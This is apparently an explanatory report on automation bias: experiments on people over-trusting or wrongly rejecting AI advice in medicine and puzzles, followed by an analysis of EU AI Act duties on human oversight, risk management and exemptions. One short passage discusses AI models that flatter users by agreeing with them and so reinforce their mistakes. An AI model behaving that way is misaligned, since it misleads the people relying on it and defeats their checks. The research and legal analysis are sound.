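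Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. A supervisor therefore couldn't find the bad decisions by asking staff which ones they felt unsure about.

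Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they classify 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong as surrender. They base this classification on the answer the person gave, which is only indirect evidence of how much the person thought. Someone who read the explanation, worked through it and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Participants may also have known that ChatGPT usually does well on short puzzles, and they had no warning that this version would fail so often. On the strategy view of reliance, that makes following it more defensible, though a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed most of the errors.

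### When people reject right advice

When an AI is very accurate, rejecting its advice can cause more errors than accepting it. In the lung pathology trial, the AI's prediction was right in 5,144 of 5,264 readings (97.7%), but the pathologists who saw it made the right diagnosis in only 4,804 (91.3%). The 120 wrong predictions can explain at most 120 of the 460 wrong diagnoses. If the trial graded the pathologists and the AI by the same standard, under-reliance therefore spoiled at least 340 readings, in which the pathologist was wrong despite seeing the right answer. By comparison, adopting wrong AI answers did harm in 12 readings, according to the trial.

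Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people are generally reluctant to take a machine's advice. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants in five experiments chose whether to bet a payment on forecasts from a statistical model or a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Across several kinds of estimate, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

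Shaw and Nave report that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it err, but frequently prefer it to human judgment in structured tasks. These findings are compatible, since Dietvorst and colleagues observed the drop in use among participants who had seen the model's mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. It was weaker, too, among professional forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. So a person may readily accept software's advice until it makes a visible mistake or contradicts them on something they think they know better.

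Seeing an AI make mistakes does not always cause people to reject it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected more of the chatbot's wrong advice than other participants did, and followed slightly more of its right advice. This result may differ from Dietvorst and colleagues' because people can check a puzzle's answer before accepting it, but can't check a forecast in advance. A person who has lost faith in a forecasting model can do little except use it less.

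For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. The same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who examined the patient separately. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work together.

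Public officials might follow advice selectively, depending on whom it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm caused a public outcry. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

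The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, but if it occurs, average rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would not reveal the discrimination unless someone calculated them separately for each group. An official who accepts unfounded suspicions about one group and dismisses sound ones about another could have an ordinary overall rate of agreement with the AI.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, consistent with the finding that people follow an algorithm no more than an expert. Much apparent deference to machines may be a general difficulty in judging advice.

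### When a person with AI does worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered a small difference. Adding AI improved people's performance on tasks they did better than the AI, but adding a person worsened the AI's performance on tasks where the AI was better.

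This pattern suggests more under-reliance than one would expect from the usual warnings about automation bias. In a task with right and wrong answers, someone who accepts all the AI's advice gets the same score as the AI. They can score lower only by overriding more right advice than wrong. Losses in tasks where the AI was better are therefore a sign of bad overrides. Widespread over-reliance should cause losses in tasks where people were better, but Vaccaro and colleagues found gains there. However, the experiments predate current language models, and an average gain does not rule out serious over-reliance in some of the experiments.

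Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of complex cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors may have dismissed its correct suggestions, or they may have asked it poor questions and so never received them. The trial did not measure which happened, so the gap is not a measure of under-reliance.

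Newer research is more favourable to AI assistance, partly because it uses an easier comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a synthesis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians using language models did better on average on several measures of diagnosis than those without them. The size of the benefit varied, and Wang and colleagues found a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The same paper describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Both findings are consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' result. In the earlier example, the loan officer got 60 answers right without advice and 78 with it, while the AI alone got 80.

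The best results come from tasks in which the AI marks something for a person to check. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such systems work well because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly.

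### Why people accept wrong advice

The time and effort of checking also make rare errors hard to catch. In the lung pathology trial, the AI made about one wrong prediction in every 44 readings. If rechecking a prediction took two minutes, a pathologist would spend almost an hour and a half to find one error. Most of those checks would seem pointless at the time, which is one reason people become complacent.

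It is less clear whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The pathologists gave up a right answer in a tenth of the readings where the AI was wrong. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did very badly with wrong advice, even though the advice was wrong for almost a third of the test scans. The two studies differ too much in their tasks and measures to settle the question. But fewer errors do leave fewer opportunities for harm. In the pathology trial, wrong advice made 12 readings worse, 0.2% of the total, while the AI helped pathologists correct 477 mistakes.

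The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took more work or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. An employer can discourage corrections in the same way by requiring a written reason for every override but none for an acceptance. Researchers have used a similar trade-off between effort and benefit to account for when people read explanations.

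Time pressure has a less consistent effect. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people unlimited time. The people with a time limit followed wrong advice about as often as the others (72.3% against 74.6%) but followed right advice less often (67.4% against 80.3%). However, the researchers found no reliable evidence that the limit made people more or less selective about which advice they followed.

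Time pressure mainly made people less able to correct a chatbot's wrong answer. Across the three experiments, the share of people who consulted a wrong chatbot, rejected its answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points under time pressure, to 6.2%. Some of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong.

Studies of pathologists also show mixed effects of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up right answers for wrong advice at about the same rate with and without time pressure, though their estimates appeared to be further from the truth when they were rushed. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes another experiment in which an AI's agreement strengthened pathologists' existing mistakes, and time pressure weakened that effect. Earlier research on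 automation found complacency when people handled several tasks at once, which is different from having a time limit on a single task, though a busy hospital ward usually has both.

Lack of expertise has a clearer effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were small, and a reader who no longer called a scan unremarkable had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm. But the study also found, as Dratsch and colleagues did, that inexperienced readers were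 the most easily misled, and it had unaided readings for comparison, which their study lacked.

Experience can also lead people to discount good advice, as it did with the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study. An employer that gives a system only to senior staff might therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. It might also gain the least from the system, since novices usually make more mistakes that the system could correct.

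Fluent answers plausibly cause over-reliance too, but the evidence for this is much weaker. A language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so good writing is little evidence of good advice. Shaw and Nave found that participants often believed a chatbot that gave confident explanations, but they did not compare it with a hesitant one. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias more likely in medicine.

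Flattery could also do harm because a model that tends to agree with its user will repeat the user's mistakes, and people find it hard to doubt an answer that two parties seem to have reached separately. In the pathology experiment described in *What's the Difference?*, pathologists became more attached to their own flawed estimates when the AI's estimates matched them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams rejected right advice more often after another AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Neither experiment used a flattering model, so they show that false agreement is dangerous but not how much of it flattery produces.

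If accountability is unclear and everyone thinks a mistake will be someone else's fault, nobody has a strong reason to check the advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using automated aids made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable could also reduce automation bias with AI, although his experiment did not test this.

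Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people check AI advice more when mistakes have consequences. They paid 238 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. Another 212 received neither money nor feedback.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
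| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, the share of people who rejected a wrong chatbot's advice after consulting it rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. That is a large improvement, but the table shows that these participants still solved about 19 percentage points fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. For the others, the difference was about 12 points. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, so they had more right answers to lose. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, and in many workplaces this kind of feedback would arrive months later or never.

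Accountability can also lead people to follow wrong advice. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following an incorrect recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. A doctor who expects more trouble for going against the software than for following it has a reason to follow it, even if they think the advice is wrong.

### Loss of skill over time

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, so they cannot show what happens to people who use AI for months. The main evidence on longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen can raise this rate. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with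 AI and 40.4% without.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland worked without such AI after becoming used to it. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they performed without AI (22.4%). The fall was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

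This observational study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The two periods fell in different parts of the year, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. A control group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped rule out a general trend. Three months is too short to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or only a habit of looking carefully, which they might soon recover.

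If the decline is real, over-reliance could grow with use. People can resist wrong advice only if they know or suspect the right answer, so a doctor whose unaided detection gets worse is less able to spot the AI's mistakes. With the AI on, readers in the breast-screening study found far fewer of the cancers it missed than the same readers found without it, so they still had the skill but were not using it. Practice without AI might preserve skill, but it would not make people pay more attention when the AI is on.

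### What the provider controls and what the deployer controls

The provider controls how often the system is wrong and what kind of mistake it tends to make. For example, it can set the ranking software to flag more doubtful licences, which also produces more false alarms. The provider also decides whether the system indicates uncertainty, whether it tends to agree with its user, and how many clicks it takes to override a suggestion. A hospital that buys the software can rarely change any of these.

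The deployer, here the hospital, controls the recruiter's working conditions. It decides whether she has an afternoon or a week for 400 applications, whether she has enough experience to judge them, and whether her manager will ask her to justify only the decisions that go against the software. If she has too little time, she will not check much of the software's advice, even if the system is well designed. The hospital can also have staff do some of their work without AI.

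The person using a bad system can't be relied on to detect that it is bad. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern. The hospital could find it by comparing its records with the model's advice, but only if the system stores that advice, and it is usually up to the provider to build in that feature.

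## What does the EU AI Act require about over-reliance?

Under the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system (the provider) must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They cover only high-risk systems, so they usually don't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

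### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Act's main provision on over-reliance is Article 14, which covers human oversight. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed much of the Act, but not Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which has five paragraphs.

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 16, rather than Article 14(1) itself, makes providers responsible for ensuring that their systems meet this and the Act's other technical requirements.

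Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, during both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The emphasis is on risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Oversight is therefore partly meant to catch errors that the provider could not remove. Over-reliance defeats that purpose because a person who approves every output will not catch those errors.

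Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. With software that ranks job applicants, a built-in measure might hide the ranking until the recruiter has opened the application. The deployer might have a second recruiter reread a sample of the rejected applications, which is possible only if the employer can spare the staff.

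Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Being aware of automation bias helps little without the other items on the list. A recruiter who suspects that a ranking is wrong also needs to know where the software tends to fail and have a way to override it.

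Paragraph 5 adds a special check for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras.

### The clause on automation bias

Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. The duty has not taken effect, so courts have not yet applied these words, and several of them are ambiguous.

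The opening words of paragraph 4 limit the whole list to what people "are enabled" to do, so the provider's duty concerns what it supplies. If a recruiter has all the information and tools she needs and still approves the ranking unread, the provider has not necessarily broken the rule. The recruiter hasn't broken it either, because Article 14 places no duty on her.

"Remain aware" suggests awareness that lasts as long as the system is in use. A single warning during installation hardly seems enough, especially if the staff have changed since. But the clause does not require people to resist automation bias once they are aware of it, or require the provider to show that people over-rely less often, and critics doubt that awareness alone achieves much.

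The clause refers to a "possible" tendency, so a provider can't wait for complaints or other evidence that its own customers over-rely before it complies. But the clause doesn't require the provider to tell overseers how strong the tendency is or who is most prone to it. In the studies of mammograms and brain scans, inexperienced readers were much more easily misled than experienced ones. A provider could arguably satisfy the clause by stating that people sometimes trust computers too much, without mentioning that new staff need closer supervision.

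The Act's phrase "automatically relying or over-relying" is broader than researchers' definitions of over-reliance. A recruiter who approves a correct ranking without reading the applications has relied on it automatically, though researchers would record her decision as a success in an experiment. The wording could help a regulator object to a habit of approving rankings this way without proving that any particular ranking was wrong, which is often impossible.

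The word "output" may not cover errors of omission. If the software wrongly marks a nurse as unlicensed, that mark is clearly an output, but if it fails to flag an expired licence, the recruiter has relied on the absence of a warning, which is less clearly one. The Act separately requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for unexpected performance, which probably covers some of these omissions.

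The clause applies "in particular" to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. This wording emphasizes those systems without excluding others, so the clause also covers a system that acts by itself under human supervision. The emphasis makes sense because a person's judgment may be the only thing that stops an advisory system's wrong output from leading to a wrong decision.

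Overseers need each ability on the list only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act lists both setting priorities for ambulances and targeting job advertisements as high-risk uses of AI, but the first could justify much stronger measures. The provider makes this judgment before any authority examines it.

### Under-reliance is missing

Article 14 protects the overseer's ability to reject the system's output, but it has no clause about under-reliance, where people reject output that is correct.

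The omission of under-reliance matters most when a system is accurate. In the lung pathology trial, under-reliance spoiled far more readings than over-reliance did. A provider of that system who warned pathologists only about automation bias would be following the wording of Article 14(4)(b), but could make their diagnoses worse.

Other parts of the Act leave room for providers to design their systems for appropriate reliance. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, which includes recognising when it is reliable. The stated aim of oversight is to reduce risks, including risks to health, and rejecting a correct cancer diagnosis creates such a risk. However, no provision expressly requires providers to warn users against too much scepticism.

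### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it matches a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans. Under Article 14(5), the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport.

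This rule is stricter than the clause on automation bias because it forbids a decision until someone has done something specific. Compliance is also easier to check afterwards, because Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the result (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A second checker adds more protection if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). If both tend to be misled by the same resemblances, the figure could be as high as 30%, in which case the second check would achieve nothing. The Act requires the two people to check separately, but both may look at the same two photographs, knowing that the system has already matched them.

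The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself. Still, a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Even where the exception applies, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a remote identification system. The officer needs something besides the match, though not necessarily a second officer.

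### Over-reliance as a foreseeable risk

Article 9 may prove more demanding than Article 14. It requires a risk management system for the whole lifetime of every high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks in intended use, evaluate risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures to address risks.

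The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Over-reliance is plainly foreseeable after decades of research on automation. Whether it is misuse depends on how the provider describes the product, because the Act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials. If a company sells its ranking as an aid for recruiters who read every application, approving the ranking without reading the applications is misuse. If it advertises the ranking as a way to avoid reading most applications, doing so is closer to the intended purpose.

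This distinction could matter because Article 9(2) is oddly drafted. Point (d) requires measures against the risks that the provider identified under point (a), which concerns intended use. Misuse appears only in point (b), which requires the provider to evaluate risks. Taken alone, those lines might allow a provider to classify over-reliance as misuse, evaluate it and take no measures against it.

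That reading is probably wrong, because Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2. Recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, also calls for mitigation measures that take account of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

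Article 9(5) also requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, use other controls where appropriate for risks it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. If a feasible change to the screen would reduce over-reliance, a provider that only added a warning would have trouble showing that it had complied. The provider must also consider the experience and training it can expect of users and the likely context of use. For recruitment software, that context could include a recruiter reviewing hundreds of applications in little time.

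Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, a software company cannot give a hospital more recruiters to check the system's advice, but it can state how much time proper checking takes.

The provider must also test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act leaves the choice of tests open, and Article 9 does not expressly require the measures to include an over-reliance rate. A provider could test how well its software ranks applicants without ever watching a recruiter use it. It would then have little basis for judging that the remaining risk of over-reliance is acceptable, a judgment Article 9 requires it to make.

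### Instructions, overseers and training

The provider's knowledge of these risks has to reach the deployer, mainly through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including:

- the system's intended purpose and expected accuracy;
- circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks, including foreseeable misuse;
- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate;
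- information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately, where applicable;
- the human oversight measures under Article 14.

Article 13(1) also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". This is the closest the Act comes to the idea of appropriate reliance. Unlike the clause on automation bias, it covers people who follow the system too little as well as those who follow it too much.

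An accuracy figure alone could increase over-reliance. In the earlier example, a recruiter who knew only the two track records did best by following the software every time. If she also knew that it often misread foreign nursing licences, she could do better by checking those applications herself and following the ranking for the rest.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must take measures to ensure they follow the system's instructions for use, and must monitor its operation. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

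Each of these four conditions addresses a different cause of over-reliance. A recruiter without competence can't recognise a bad recommendation, and one without training may not know how the software fails. If she needs her manager's permission to override the software, she lacks authority. "Support" is the vaguest, since the Act does not define it. It could reasonably include enough time to read the applications, but an employer might defend a heavy workload by citing Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

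Article 4, on AI literacy, is a weaker requirement but applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. Over-reliance is an obvious risk to include, though Article 4 does not mention it.

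The AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) still describes the goal as a "sufficient level" of literacy, but the amended article no longer contains that phrase. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

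Article 4's softer wording does not weaken Article 26(2). An employer may satisfy Article 4 by offering all its staff a short online course, but once the high-risk duties begin, the people overseeing its recruitment software will need whatever training that oversight requires.

### How the wording developed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the clause on automation bias, in almost the same words. Legislators made larger changes to the text around it. The proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, whereas the final Act requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The proposal also required two people to confirm a biometric identification. The final Act added a requirement that they do so separately and an exception for police and border authorities.

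In the proposal, a recital said that the people overseeing an AI system should have competence, training and authority. The final Act makes this a binding duty on deployers and requires support for overseers as well.

In an October 2021 resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice, the European Parliament warned against trusting AI tools too much because they seem objective and scientific. It also called for authorities to have the knowledge and confidence to question or override an algorithm's recommendation. Parliament's 2023 negotiating position on the Act would have required, in Article 14 itself, that overseers have AI literacy, support and authority.

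Recital 73 of the final Act explains human oversight but does not mention automation bias. It calls for systems to include mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene, but it does not explain why people accept bad advice or what a provider could do about it. This leaves little official explanation of the clause.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to White & Case, the delay gives businesses more time to understand and implement technical standards and guidelines, many of which were unfinished.

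The Commission had proposed a flexible start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties would have begun no later than six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates, which still stood in early October 2026. The disadvantage is that the duties will begin even if the standards are late.

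If a company puts recruitment software on the market before the 2 December 2027 deadline, the high-risk duties will apply only if the software's design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an old version after the deadline without meeting those duties. For systems intended for public authorities, however, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This rule might cover a public hospital but not a private one using the same software.

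### Fines

A provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger firms that the Act calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two. A software group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

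These are maximums. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the circumstances, including the harm done, the number of people affected, whether the company was negligent and what it did to reduce the harm. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the fines a public hospital could face depend on which country it is in.

Fines of this size apply to breaches of the provider's duties under Article 16, which include complying with Articles 9, 13 and 14, and of the deployer's duties under Article 26. They do not apply to breaches of the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Member states can still set their own penalties for those breaches, because the Act requires them to have rules on penalties for any infringement.

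### What this means for a CV-ranking tool

For the hospital's ranking software, which counts as high-risk, the main duties divide as follows once they apply.

| Subject | The software company (provider) | The hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of over-reliance | Assesses it before sale and reduces it through design where feasible | Monitors the software in use, and suspends it and alerts the company and authorities if it may present a serious risk |
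| Information | Supplies instructions covering accuracy, limitations, foreseeable misuse and oversight | Uses the software according to those instructions |
| Human oversight | Enables recruiters to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the ranking and override it | Assigns recruiters with competence, training, authority and support |
| AI literacy | Supports its own staff's AI literacy | Supports the AI literacy of staff who use the software |
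| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Applicants | No direct duty to inform them | Tells them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them |

These duties depend on one another. In a hypothetical case, a company tests its recruitment software before launch by asking recruiters to judge applications with the software's help and planting 20 wrong rankings. The recruiters accept 12 of them. Because this shows a real risk of over-reliance, the company redesigns the screen to hide the ranking until the recruiter has read the application and recorded an opinion. In a second test, recruiters accept 7 of the 20. The Act sets no maximum over-reliance rate, so the company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and be ready to defend that decision to an authority.

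The company also finds that the software often misreads foreign licences, and that recruiters need about three minutes to check an application properly. It puts both facts in the instructions and tells deployers to allow that much time. For 400 applications, that takes 20 hours. If the hospital gives its recruiter one four-hour afternoon, she has 36 seconds for each. The hospital would then not be following the instructions, and it would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support.

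If the instructions had only told recruiters to use their own judgment, it would be much harder to show that the hospital had done anything wrong. The hospital's obligations therefore depend partly on how specific the company makes its instructions. The company has a commercial reason to keep them vague, because customers buy ranking software to save time and may not want a product that requires 20 hours of reading.

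A nurse whom the hospital turns down on the basis of the ranking can ask it for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision if she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. But the Act does not require the hospital to record what the recruiter thought before seeing the ranking, so the hospital may be unable to show whether the recruiter made an independent judgment.

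## Which AI advice falls outside those duties?

Most AI advice falls outside the high-risk duties. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Many systems fall outside the duties because their intended use is not on the Act's list, which also omits much everyday use of chatbots. A system with a listed use can still be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system's classification does not depend on whether its design makes people likely to over-rely on it.

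### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The exemption does not cover AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The main guide to these conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version had apparently not appeared by mid-November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described the guidance as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the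 EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The table pairs each condition with an example that the draft accepts and a feature that would rule a tool out.

| Condition | A tool that could qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | It sorts school applications by the grade applied for | It scores or ranks them, or labels material "useful" or "less useful" |
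| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | It polishes the style of a judgment that a judge has drafted | It proposes a substantially different result |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | It compares officials' completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | It replaces or influences those decisions without proper human review |
| (d) It performs a preparatory task | It gives an official the general legal provisions on a benefit | It recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular claim |

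A tool needs to meet only one condition, and its provider does not have to prove separately that it is harmless. However, the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, in light of the requirement that the tool not materially influence the outcome. It takes its test from recital 53, under which an exempt tool does not affect the substance of a decision, and therefore does not affect its outcome. A tool that makes a specific recommendation about a case does not meet the condition for preparatory tasks, even if a person makes the final decision.

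The hospital's ranking software therefore cannot qualify as a procedural or preparatory tool. Even if it could, it would not be exempt, because the exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as health, reliability or performance at work, so software that predicts which nurses will do the job well is profiling them. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgment or prediction about them.

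Profiling can make a system high-risk even if the people profiled are not the ones the decision concerns. In one of the draft's examples, a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions might fit condition (c), but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A company also cannot avoid the duties by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. If one module extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description and a third ranks the results, the European Commission would assess the three together. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a listed use.

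### The provider makes the assessment

The provider decides whether its system qualifies and does not need an authority's approval. Before putting the system on the market, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why its use is on the list, which condition the system meets and why it does not profile people.

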